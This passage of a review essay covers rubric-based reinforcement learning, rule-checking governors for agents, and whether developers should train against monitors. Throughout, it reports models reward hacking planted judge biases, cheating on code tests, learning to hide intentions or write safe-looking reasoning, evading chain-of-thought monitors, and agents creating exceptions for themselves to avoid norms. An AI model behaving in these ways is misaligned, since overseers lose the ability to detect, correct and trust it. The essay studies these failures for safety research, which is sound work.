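| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

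Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding up points across individual criteria accounts for part of the loss. Changing the weights did not help, which suggests that adjusting a readable rubric's numbers may not be enough to correct it. Even ProRubric left the model well below where it started, partly because points still add up across groups and longer answers still earn more of them.

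A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric, but this approach is somewhat less readable because nobody can see how much each criterion counted. Fine-tuning the model to imitate existing answers from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3. This supports the suspicion that Gaebler and colleagues' gentle training avoided most of the problem.

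### Repairing the rubric

Dai and colleagues repair each rubric before training on it. One copy of a model writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. Another copy writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer does not score at least 0.20 higher, the model revises the task and rubric and adds criteria that separate the two answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs defects before training.

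Nearly 99 per cent of the unrepaired rubrics failed this test. Repairing them cut the useless answer's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01, but after the first repair the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the attacks scored 0.533 on a professional medical benchmark, compared with 0.506 for a similar system trained without them. The repairs are worthwhile, but two rounds do not make a rubric safe to optimise without limit.

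Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric keeps revising the rubric during training. The judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest score counts, so an answer that scores 0.9 for satisfying the criterion but 0.1 for containing the required content gets 0.1. At the end of each stage, the system gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails, within limits that keep optional criteria below essential ones. It also rewrites unclear criteria, accepting a revision only if it brings the judge into closer agreement with a reference panel and a separate review finds the meaning unchanged.

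These revisions raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, by 6 to 20 points over standard rubric training. On the harder part of HealthBench, they raised the smallest Qwen model's score from 10.6 to 13.0, but a different training algorithm without them reached 13.3. Each result comes from a single run.

Training a new model on the final rubric alone gave 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions helped because they matched the errors the model was making at each stage. If so, the final rubric does not explain the trained model's behaviour, and an auditor would also need every earlier version.

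### Detecting hacking

Developers can also watch for reward hacking and stop training when it begins. To test detectors, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as praising itself or using certain words. Models exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between training steps 68 and 478. They usually started sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

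The researchers then gave an AI agent the training logs without telling it about the bonus. The agent compared early and late answers and identified the start of hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six. These results are encouraging, but each run had only one planted bias, and because hacking occurred in all six, the results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

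Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that needs no second judge. They show the model the rubric, collect the answers it writes, and measure how likely the model would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. In all four of their runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak judges' scores peaked only at or near the end of training, so they gave no sign that training should stop earlier.

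### What readable criteria still offer

Readable criteria do not necessarily train the best model. In the chat experiment by Xia and colleagues, an ordinary reward model scored 77.1 and the rubric scored 67.4. The benchmark somewhat favoured the reward model, because it compares whole replies, which is what the reward model learns to do. Combining the two scored highest, at 79.6.

With a rubric, people can locate and name an error. Xia and colleagues could trace the longer answers to neglected criteria about conciseness, and Mahmoud and colleagues could count which kinds of requirement the judge failed to enforce. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) gives a small example from tests of AI agents. A judge using general instructions passed nine of 52 failed attempts, while a judge using a learned rubric passed six. For each of the three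 extra failures the second judge caught, the rubric identified the criterion that the agent had broken.

An error is also easier to correct once it has been named. Dai and colleagues repaired the rubric for one case about an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and several past falls. The answer being graded gave the patient one point for age on a standard stroke-risk scale instead of two, and recommended a reduced dose of a blood thinner without the test results needed to justify it. The original rubric penalised neither mistake. After the repair added criteria for both, the average reward on that task fell from 0.94 to 0.48.

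## How can explicit norms govern an agent while it acts?

Rubrics and rewards change what a system tends to do, but even a well-trained system sometimes takes actions it should never take. A governor checks the system's actions while it runs. This requires norms that a program can apply to the current situation, and most researchers write them in some form of logic.

### Writing norms in logic

Deontic logic, the logic of duties, has three basic operators. O(p) means that p is obligatory, P(p) that it is permitted, and F(p) that it is forbidden. Forbidding p is the same as requiring not-p, and p is permitted whenever it is not forbidden. A condition goes after a vertical bar, so F(stop | on the road) means that a vehicle must not stop while on the road.

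Rules use words such as "steal", while a computer may observe only that someone left a shop with an item and didn't pay. *Constitutive norms* define when observed facts like these count as an act such as stealing. In an example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), leaving without paying counts as stealing unless the person is the shop's manager.

Temporal logic has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". One version, PCTL, also attaches probabilities. The PCTL formula P≥0.85(no hazard until goal) requires a robot to have at least an 85 per cent chance of reaching its goal without first entering a hazard.

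A governor can enforce the rule "Never push anyone off the bridge" by blocking the push, because the rule would be broken at that definite moment. "Eventually rescue the person in the water" is harder to enforce because the rescue could always come later. A useful rule about drowning therefore needs a deadline, such as "within ten steps".

### A rule, its exception and its breach

Alcaraz's main example is a taxi. The law forbids stopping on the road, but the taxi company claims an exception for letting passengers in and out. The police withdraw the exception on high-speed roads or when there is a parking space nearby. Suppose we add a rule that a vehicle which has stopped illegally must switch on its warning lights.

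| What the taxi does | Rules broken |
|---|---|
| Stops for a passenger, with no parking space nearby | 0 |
| Stops beside a free parking space, lights on | 1 |
| Stops beside a free parking space, lights off | 2 |

In the first row the exception suspends the rule, so the taxi does nothing wrong. In the other rows the rule still applies. Switching on the lights fulfils the new duty, but the stop is still illegal.

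The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that the simplest deontic logic has trouble with duties that arise from a breach. Suppose vehicles that stop illegally must turn their warning lights on, and all others must keep them off to avoid confusing other drivers. This logic derives duties from ideal situations, in which everyone obeys every rule. The taxi doesn't stop illegally in those situations, so its lights ought to be off. But the taxi has in fact stopped illegally, so its lights ought to be on, which contradicts the first conclusion.

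A common solution ranks all situations instead of considering only ideal ones. For the taxi, driving on with the lights off is best, stopping with the lights on is worse, and stopping with the lights off is worst. O(p | q) means that p is true in the best situations in which q is true. Given that the taxi has stopped, the best remaining situation has the lights on, so the contradiction disappears. A governor needs such a ranking whenever every available action breaks some rule, because a plain list of forbidden actions would then rule out everything.

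### The ethical governor and the shield

In the late 2000s the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots. When the robot's controller proposes to fire, the governor checks the situation against constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It blocks the shot if firing would break a prohibition or if no obligation calls for it. Otherwise, the governor searches for the weapon and aim that would do the least harm to bystanders, and weighs that harm against the military need.

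Arkin's design makes refusal the default. It guarantees that the robot will not fire in violation of its constraints, provided that the governor receives correct information. If the robot's sensors misidentify a funeral as a military gathering, the governor could permit an attack that the constraints prohibit.

The *shield*, which Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced in 2017, also looks ahead. Designers write a safety rule in temporal logic and a simplified model of everything the environment might do next. A program treats these as a game between the agent and the environment, and finds all the situations from which the agent can keep obeying the rule whatever the environment does. The shield then blocks any action that might take the agent out of this set. If a delivery robot needs two steps to brake, for example, the shield blocks any acceleration that could leave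 it too close to a pedestrian to stop in time.

A shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, even while it is still learning. The guarantee holds only if the agent starts in one of the safe situations and the environment does nothing that the model leaves out. For example, a shielded car could still hit a pedestrian who runs faster than its designers allowed for.

### Vegan Pac-Man

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player can earn extra points by eating ghosts for a short time after swallowing a power pellet. In 2021 Emery Neufeld and colleagues tested a *normative supervisor* on a "vegan" version of the game, in which Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. They added the supervisor to an agent that had already learned to play for points.

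Before each move, the supervisor turns the state of the game into facts. A constitutive norm connects these facts to the rule against eating ghosts by counting a move onto a vulnerable ghost as eating it. A theorem prover then works out which moves comply with the norms, and the agent makes the compliant move it expects to earn the most points. If no move complies, the supervisor allows the least bad ones. The supervised agent ate almost no ghosts.

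Operators can change the rules without retraining the agent, and can see which rule excluded a move. The supervisor guarantees the best available choice at each step, but because it only considers the next move, it cannot prevent the agent from reaching a position with no compliant move. For example, Pac-Man might make only compliant moves down a corridor and still end up trapped between two vulnerable ghosts, where any move would break a rule.

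People also have to write the rules, though a program can help. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Constrained Behavioural Policies* (2025) presents Symplex, which learns logical rules from demonstrations. In a Pac-Man test, it complied about as well as earlier systems with hand-written rules.

### Improving a policy under a norm

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, plan for the whole course of events. The agent's mission is a reward, and its norm is a PCTL formula stating what the agent ought to bring about. Their algorithm works as follows:

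1. It finds a policy that satisfies the norm.
2. In one situation, it calculates how likely the agent would be to satisfy the norm after each available action if it then followed the current policy.
3. It discards the actions whose probability is below the required level.
4. It switches to the remaining action with the highest expected reward, if that is an improvement.
5. It repeats this for every situation until nothing changes.

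Makarova and Abbas give a proof that the final policy satisfies the norm and that no single permitted change would improve it. The proof has a gap, because step 3 checks the probability from the current situation, while the norm applies from the start. Suppose the norm requires an 85 per cent chance of reaching the goal safely. The robot has a 90 per cent chance of reaching a junction and otherwise falls into a hazard. From the junction, a slow route always succeeds, and a faster route with a higher reward succeeds 85 per cent of the time. The fast route just passes the check at the junction, but it reduces the overall chance of success from 90 per cent to 0.9 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent. Recalculating the probability from the start before accepting each change would fix this.

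The algorithm can also stop at a mediocre policy. In a small grid world with six situations, it stopped at a policy with a value of 26.03, while the best policy that satisfied the norm had a value of 78.71. Letting it sometimes try random actions helped. In a harder test, where the robot had to avoid a hazard, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs under the best setting.

Makarova and Abbas assume that the designer knows the probability of every result of every action, and they leave conflicts between norms for later work. Both choices are reasonable for a small grid, but nobody knows those probabilities for an agent that writes emails or runs code.

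### Learning which stops are forbidden

Neufeld also designed an agent that learns about violations by experience, so that it doesn't need such a table. It has two value functions, one that forecasts reward and one that forecasts violations. Suppose a taxi agent has learned these forecasts:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 20 | 1 |
| Use a parking space nearby | 14 | 0.02 |
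| Drive past | 5 | 0 |

The agent first discards every action whose expected violations exceed a set limit, then picks the remaining action with the most reward. It parks nearby if the limit is 0.05 but drives past the passenger if the limit is 0, even though the 0.02 expected violations for parking nearby may only be an error in the estimate. If every action exceeds the limit, the agent takes the one with the fewest expected violations.

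Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO design builds on this agent and adds a "judge" that can recognise exceptions. The judge contains a model of each stakeholder, such as the taxi company and the police. After each action, it collects each model's arguments about the situation and records which arguments attack which. It then accepts every argument that no remaining argument attacks, removes the arguments that the accepted ones attack, and repeats these steps.

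If the taxi stops with no parking space nearby, no argument counters the company's argument for an exception. That argument defeats the rule, so the judge reports no violation. If there is a space nearby, the police argument defeats the company's, so the rule stands and the judge reports −1. The agent learns to predict these reports.

Alcaraz took the debate between stakeholders from *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018), where, in one example, a family, a manufacturer and the legal system have different norms for a smart home. *The Jiminy Advisor* picks out the permissible actions in advance, which is hard if their consequences are uncertain, so Alcaraz's judge considers only the situation that results. Alcaraz also notes that a company may not want to disclose all its arguments.

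If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders may decide between them. If it doesn't, the judge treats the norm as defeated, so an unresolved disagreement counts as permission. A designer who wanted a cautious agent would need to reverse this default.

An operator can also mark a norm as in force or suspended, and the trained agent adapts. Alcaraz suggests excluding the most sensitive norms from this control, because an attacker might misuse it. Adding a new norm would take more training.

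Alcaraz tested the design on a simulated taxi and lists formal guarantees as future work. A trained agent follows its own forecasts of violations, so it can break a norm when a forecast is wrong. It may also learn to create exceptions for itself. For example, if an off-duty taxi could switch its status to "in service", it might do so just to be allowed to stop, which would defeat the purpose of the rule without a recorded violation. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and doubts that more careful rules alone would prevent it, since programmers have often missed flaws in their own designs.

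The thesis also includes ARIA, an algorithm that learns exceptions from records of behaviour. This would save designers work, but common breaches could look like exceptions. If taxi drivers often ignored free parking spaces, ARIA might treat this as an exception to the rule.

### Reasons learned from corrections

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz has people correct the agent's reasons directly. In her example, a robot must deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may get in its way, and people in the water will drown unless it rescues them soon.

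The robot's moral theory is a list of default rules, each linking a fact to a duty. If someone is in the water, the robot has a reason to rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it has a reason not to push them off. If the robot ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, tells it that it had a reason to help, and the robot adds the missing rule. The judge can also teach the robot which duty comes first when duties conflict. The robot uses a different component for each kind of duty, so a shield can enforce the ban on pushing while a separately trained network carries out rescues.

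Dargasz says that a robot which learned to put rescue first, and pushed someone off the bridge to save another person, would arguably be reasoning soundly. Many people would disagree, and the case shows that rules with fixed priorities can be readable and still leave out consequences that matter. Putting rescue first might be acceptable if the robot could pull both people out afterwards, but the robot would follow the same priorities if the person it pushed were certain to drown. Dargasz's experiments used a program with fixed rules as the moral judge, so they did not test whether people would give consistent corrections.

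### Arguments that appeal to values

The police and the taxi company disagree partly because safety matters more to one and service to the other. Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* introduced a way to represent this. Each argument promotes a value, and an attack fails if the attacked argument's value is more important than the attacker's. Researchers call a particular ranking of the values an "audience" (*Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, 2019).

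Suppose one argument is that the taxi should stop because the passenger needs to get out, and another is that it should not stop because that would endanger other traffic. The first promotes service and the second promotes safety. An audience that ranks safety higher rejects the stop, and one that ranks service higher accepts it. A third argument, that the road is closed to other traffic and so nobody is in danger, also promotes safety. It therefore defeats the second argument whichever value ranks higher, and both audiences accept the stop. Bench-Capon's main result is that some arguments have to be accepted under any ranking, so people can sometimes agree on an action without agreeing on their priorities.

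*CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues) applies a similar idea to decisions that depend on context. Its model contains the available options, observable features of the world, and values that rank the possible states of those features. In the paper's example, a garden sprinkler serves two values: functioning, which favours a watered garden, and conservation, which favours using no water. Functioning ranks higher by default.

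An argument in CAVA consists of an option, a feature it affects, and the chain of values that makes the effect desirable. On a dry day, the only acceptable argument is "switch the sprinkler on, because it will water the garden". When it rains, the garden in the model gets watered even with the sprinkler off, and functioning no longer outranks conservation. Both options then have an acceptable argument, but CAVA recommends leaving the sprinkler off because that serves both values.

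Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy allows the importance of values to change with context, and CAVA also lets a context add or remove values and features. If two contexts conflict, the more specific one takes precedence, so a context for rain on a Sunday would override the context for rain.

Two contexts can conflict without either being more specific. Suppose a ban on garden watering puts conservation first and a newly sown lawn puts functioning first. If both contexts apply, the published definitions do not produce a model. Adding a context for the combination would not help, because the original two would still conflict. The designer would have to foresee the conflict and rewrite the original contexts so that they never apply together.

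### Values that choose the goals

The governors above limit an agent that already has a task. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests ValuePlanner in a simulated home. ValuePlanner uses values to decide what to do when nobody has given instructions. It has seven values, adapted from Schwartz's list, and a set of weights that acts as the agent's personality.

A language model proposes a list of goals, such as a tidy table, and criticises and revises the list over several rounds. A conventional planning program turns each goal into a sequence of actions. If the program shows that none exists, the language model revises the goal. The program filters out only plans that are impossible under its written rules about the home. Zhang and colleagues note that the agent could not learn that a bowl can also serve as a lid.

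They tested it in ten scenarios, combining five personalities with two starting conditions, such as tired and hungry. The table compares ValuePlanner with the rival that had the highest value gain (D2A) and a simpler one that plans one step at a time (ReAct):

| Agent | Total value gained | Match with assigned values | Kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| D2A | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
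| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.1 |

ValuePlanner scored much higher than ReAct on value gained, but its behaviour matched its assigned priorities no better. A language model did the scoring, and ValuePlanner's planning rounds aimed at the same kind of score, so the gain may partly reflect an ability to earn high scores from a language model. However, Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with the choices of 13 people and found a strong correlation. They also present the variety of actions as evidence against reward hacking, but repeated actions earned less credit, so an agent gaming the score would also have had a reason to vary its actions.

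The critical rounds made the biggest difference, raising the gain from 12.42 with none to 17.08 with four. Revising the plan after each completed goal did not raise the gain. Without this step, the agent scored 18.30, though slightly more of its actions failed.

ValuePlanner would govern an agent poorly by itself because it adds up weighted values, so a large enough gain in pleasure can outweigh a loss of order. Schwartz's list of values includes conformity, which covers following rules, but Zhang and colleagues merged it into a broader value called stewardship because the simulated home had no other people in it.

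### Readable parts and an unreadable whole

CAVA is the reasoning part of a larger system, CAVA Bodega, which Jack McKinlay describes in a doctoral thesis, *CAVA for Value Alignment* (2026). CAVA Press uses neural networks to extract value concepts from policy documents, CAVA reasons about those concepts by argument, and the full system produces decisions with explanations. McKinlay concludes that readable symbolic parts don't automatically make the whole system explainable.

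In the sprinkler example, an explanation can show that the rain context was active and how that changed the decision, but not why a neural network classified the weather as rain or why another network read a council's water policy as ranking conservation first. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) makes the general point that such explanations are faithful to the symbolic calculation but don't show how the neural part produced its symbols.

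*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) describes what an auditor needs to know about a decision: why the process reached this step, what evidence the model considered, and whether the decision met the formal constraints. The auditor can reliably establish the first and last from the process record and the log of constraint checks. But the model reconstructs its account of the evidence afterwards, and that account may not match the calculation that produced the decision.

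Some of these errors are easier to correct than others. If CAVA Press extracts the wrong priority from a policy, someone can compare the extracted list with the document before anyone uses it. Weather misclassifications happen while the system runs, often with nobody watching. A careful designer would therefore test the neural parts separately and log their inputs alongside the arguments.

The same gap affects governors that check text against written policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper from Amazon, proposes a guardrail that uses formal logic, with a target "soundness" of at least 99 per cent. It defines soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. If the guardrail makes 10,000 decisions and approves only 200 requests, 100 of them wrongly, its soundness is 99 per cent even though half its approvals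 are wrong. An operator deciding whether to act on an approval would also need to know what share of approvals are correct.

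## Can the same representation both train a system and check it?

Suppose the café assistant's developers write the rule "never approve a budget that leaves out a major cost". They can penalise violations during training, and operators can give the same rule to a governor that blocks replies that break it. Customers, auditors and regulators then have a single standard to read and argue about. If the training rubric and the governor's rules are separate documents, people outside the company may never learn which one explains the assistant's behaviour.

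A single standard also stops training from rewarding what the governor forbids. An assistant trained only to please users would keep writing flattering replies, and the governor would have to catch every one. Experiments by Anthropic suggest that such contradictions affect what a model learns. Models trained on flawed examples, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem, learned less of this cheating when the training instructions openly asked for it, and they picked up the useful skills almost as well. This is probably because cheating under ordinary instructions teaches a model to cheat in general, while cheating on request teaches it to follow requests. The experiments had no governor, so they support the argument only indirectly.

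Developers would also have only one text to correct. A governor would apply the corrected rule at once, but developers would still have to retrain the model to change its behaviour. A mistake in the shared representation would affect both training and checking. For example, Osman and d'Inverno's inverted formula for reciprocity would train a system to favour people who ask for help and never offer it, and a governor using the same formula would approve the result.

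### How training uses up a check

Using the same representation to train and check a system causes trouble even when the standard is right. Every practical check misses some violations. Training on the check removes the violations it detects, because only those reduce the system's reward. The violations left over are the ones the check misses, so it is least informative about the behaviour that remains.

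Suppose a system breaks a rule in 10 per cent of cases and the check misses 5 per cent of violations. Then 0.5 per cent of all cases are violations that nobody notices. If training removes every violation that the check catches, the figures for 10,000 cases are:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 50 |
| Reported by the check | 950 | 0 |
| Missed by the check | 50 | 50 |
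| Share of violations reported | 95% | 0% |

Total harm has fallen, since the system breaks the rule one twentieth as often. But the check no longer gives evidence of how often the system breaks it. Before training, operators who knew that the check caught 95 per cent of violations could estimate from 950 reports that there had been 1,000 violations. After training, there are no reports, so the same calculation gives zero violations although there were 50. A perfect system would also produce no reports. If operators take the lack of reports as proof that the system follows the rule and give it access to bank accounts or medical records, the remaining 50 violations could do more damage than the original 1,000.

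A test result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test's catch rate. *Calibrating alignment evals* compares two tests that a model passes 97 per cent of the time, one that catches 60 per cent of problems and one that catches 99 per cent. If neither raises false alarms, the true failure rate is 5 per cent with the first test and about 3 per cent with the second. Developers can estimate a catch rate by planting known violations, much as Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge. They would have to repeat the estimate after training on the check, and it would still cover only the kinds of violation they had thought to plant.

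### Where the argument is weaker

Some checks have almost no blind spots. If a rule forbids an agent to make any payment above 1,000 euros, a program can inspect every payment, and training the agent on the rule doesn't make the program less reliable. The agent could still make two payments of 600 euros, but that gap would be in the rule, not in the program. The argument is strongest for values such as honesty, where a language model has to judge and the rule's wording also leaves gaps.

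Training also rarely removes every violation that a check catches. If it removed 90 per cent of the visible violations, 95 would remain along with the 50 hidden ones, and the check would still catch 66 per cent of the remaining violations.

The most uncertain assumption is that training leaves the hidden violations unchanged. A system penalised for obvious lies might become more honest in general, which would also reduce the 50 hidden violations. It might instead learn to lie less obviously. If one in ten of the 950 visible violations changed into a form that the check misses, 145 hidden violations would remain. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* analyses the problem for models that hide their real aims. Its first calculation assumes that training removes only the models a monitor can detect, and the post concludes that developers should almost never train against such a monitor.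 It then adds a coefficient for generalisation, because the conclusion depends heavily on how far the effects of training generalise.

How far the effects of training spread seems to depend on the training material. In 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that training on situations very similar to a blackmail test greatly reduced blackmail on that test but did not improve behaviour on a held-out assessment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably improved behaviour even on tests that looked nothing like the training material.

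### Training on a model's written reasoning

The best evidence about training a system on a check comes from *chains of thought*, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. A second model can read this reasoning and flag plans to cheat. This check differs from a model of human values, but developers face the same choice of whether to use it for training or monitoring.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that including a monitor of agents' reasoning in the reward made the agents more capable and better behaved under light optimisation, but that heavier optimisation risked teaching them to hide their intentions.

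*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers an explanation by separating penalties that conflict with what a model needs to write to earn its reward from those that do not. In one task, a length penalty led a model tracking coin flips to use abbreviations that a reader could not interpret with confidence. By the same reasoning, a model that is rewarded for the results of a shortcut and penalized for mentioning it earns the most by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. Developers should therefore first remove the reward for the shortcut.

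Google seems to work partly this way. Its safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes using monitors to find and fix weaknesses in training environments, but avoiding their output as a training signal. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a monitor also reads an agent's actions and reasoning in real time to block violations.

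### Saving the check for the end

Mowshowitz's 2025 essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* generalizes this policy into a rule that developers should train on a model's output but never on the technique they use to find out how the model produced it. There is a probabilistic argument for the rule.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a developer with many ideas for training a model, 10 per cent of which would produce a well-behaved model. A test passes 90 per cent of good models and 10 per cent of bad ones. If the developer runs the test only after training, discards every model that fails and starts again with another idea, 90 good and 90 bad models out of 1,000 would pass, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being good. If the developer instead adds the test to the training objective, and bad models can learn to pass with a small change,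 nearly every model passes and a passing model's chance of being good stays at about 10 per cent.

Both procedures select for passing the test, but discarding a failed model doesn't teach the next one how to pass. The post compares the procedures to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and pays the first passer-by who looks up the translation.

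The post concedes that the gain depends on how common good models are and how much more often they pass the test than bad ones. If only 1 per cent of models are good and they pass twice as often as bad ones, saving the test for checking raises the chance of a good model to only 2 per cent. A commenter added that the ideas may well succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less.

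*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* disputes the conclusion that training on the test is always worse. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a passing model is good = odds before the test × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models)

Training on the test pushes the second factor towards 1, but it may raise the first, the odds before the test. In the example, those odds are 1 to 9 and the second factor is 9, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being good. Suppose early training on the test steered models towards good behaviour before their habits had set, so that 60 per cent turned out good. Even if every bad model then passed, a passing model would have a 60 per cent chance of being good, compared with 50 per cent if the test were kept out of training.

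Cost also matters, because 18 per cent of models pass in the example and the developer would train between five and six on average before keeping one. A company that can afford only one large run has to care more about the odds, before any test, that its model is good. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also recommends being more open to training on imperfect signs of good behaviour, while accepting that this partly rewards hidden misbehaviour.

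These replies are enough to reject an absolute ban, but they don't weaken the case for reserving some checks. A developer who trains on every available test may produce a better model but will have no good way to tell. Developers who choose which early habits to train are guessing how models generalise, and a reserved test lets them check whether they guessed right.

### One text, several judges

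A compromise is to share the written standard and separate the components that apply it. One judge scores outputs in training, and a different one governs or audits the finished system. The café rule stays public and single, while each judge has its own blind spots. Continuing the earlier example, the number of violations that take effect in 10,000 cases would be:

| Arrangement | Violations that take effect |
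|---|---|
| No training on the check and no governor | 1,000 |
| The check used only in training | 50 |
| The check used only as a governor | 50 |
| The same check used for both | 50 |
| A different governor that misses 5% of the remaining violations | 2.5 |
| A different governor that misses 60% of the remaining violations | 30 |

If training removes every violation a check catches, using the same check again to govern the system stops no more. Real training is less thorough, so the second use still catches some violations. A different governor stops more, especially if its mistakes overlap little with those of the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak judge and a strong one made the same three kinds of mistake in similar proportions, which suggests that the 60 per cent row is more realistic than the 5 per cent row. For example, two language models from similar sources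 may both accept a vague hint about the rent as a warning. The mistakes of a judge and a program that compares the budget with a list of standard costs would probably overlap less.

Separate judges cannot repair a gap in the text they share, so somebody also has to grade some outputs without the rubric.

### Criteria kept out of training

Developers can also keep part of the standard out of training and use it only for testing. The physicians' appropriateness criteria served this purpose in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where they revealed a decline that the training rubric had missed. But if developers withhold a whole value, the system gets no training in it and the public can't see the full standard. Developers could instead publish and train on the value but reserve particular cases for testing, as schools publish a syllabus but keep the exam questions secret. For example, they could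 train on "do not mislead people about money" and reserve cases such as a loan with a hidden fee. The reserved cases would show whether the system had learned the value or only the training examples.

Keeping a check out of training is hard in practice. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the model's reasoning to the training signal by mistake. Redwood counts this as at least the second such incident at Anthropic.

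Even rare accidental grading of a model's reasoning can matter. In its review of OpenAI's study of such grading, Redwood describes a hypothetical model that mentions misaligned goals in 0.1 per cent of its reasoning. If a faulty grader sees 1.5 per cent of episodes and penalises only those mentions, it affects about 15 episodes in a million. The model could still learn to stop mentioning the goals, and its average score for readable reasoning would stay the same even though the reasoning no longer revealed them.

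Training pressure can also affect a reserved check indirectly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that models trained only on their final outputs can still learn to write reasoning that looks safe. One cause is that the habit of producing safe-looking text carries over from the answer to the reasoning. The other is that safe-looking reasoning tends to precede safe-looking answers, so rewarding the answers also reinforces the reasoning. The paper reports two countermeasures that helped. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar side effect of the common penalty for drifting from a model's original behaviour. With the penalty, a model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

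Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but for now does worse on hard tasks as a result. A check kept out of training is therefore most informative on tasks that are difficult for the model. It still becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use its results to choose their next training method, though much more slowly than if they trained on it.

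### A part that learning cannot change

LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost is another compromise. Training cannot lower the standard, but it cannot remove the standard's blind spots either. In the 10,000 cases above, the check never changed, and it still flagged nothing after training.

A fixed limit is most useful where a program can decide every case and the limit acts as a barrier. A governor that blocks payments above 1,000 euros protects the account whether or not the system trained on the same limit. Its usefulness doesn't depend on how many violations it reports, because it only has to stop payments, not measure honesty. A frozen network that scores empathy is a less reliable check if the system also trained on it, because the system can learn its blind spots. Revising the network between versions, as one of Byrnes's readers suggested, would move the blind spots, but a version trained on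 the revised score could learn the new ones.

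## What if people read the same value differently?

Suppose the café assistant praises the menu, adds "do check your costs", and never mentions the missing rent. Four reviewers judge the reply on honesty, kindness, and the rule "warn users about serious gaps in a budget". Ana thinks the reply was dishonest but that kindness mattered more. Ben thinks it was honest because every sentence in it was true. Carla and Dev agree about what honesty means, but Carla counts "do check your costs" as a warning and Dev doesn't.

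Ana's verdict depends on how she weights the values, and Ben's depends on how he defines honesty. Carla and Dev apply the same text differently. A developer can accommodate Ana by changing a number, but would need another definition of honesty for Ben and a clearer rule for Carla and Dev.

### Combining different weights

Even if everyone means the same thing by honesty, an assistant that serves them all needs one weight for it. Suppose three people give honesty weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, and give the rest to kindness. A method known as lp-regression picks the compromise weight c that makes this sum as small as possible:

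|0.2 − c|^p + |0.2 − c|^p + |0.9 − c|^p

The number p controls how much large disagreements count. When p = 1, the best compromise is the median, and when p = 2 it is the mean. As p grows without limit, only the largest disagreement matters, and the compromise moves to the midpoint between the extremes. The last column of the table shows which of the café policies from the earlier example (blunt, gentle or flattering) would score highest under each compromise.

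| Method | Compromise weight | Total distance from the three people | Distance from the least satisfied person | Assistant's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Flattering |
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.47 | Flattering |
| Midpoint | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.35 | Blunt |

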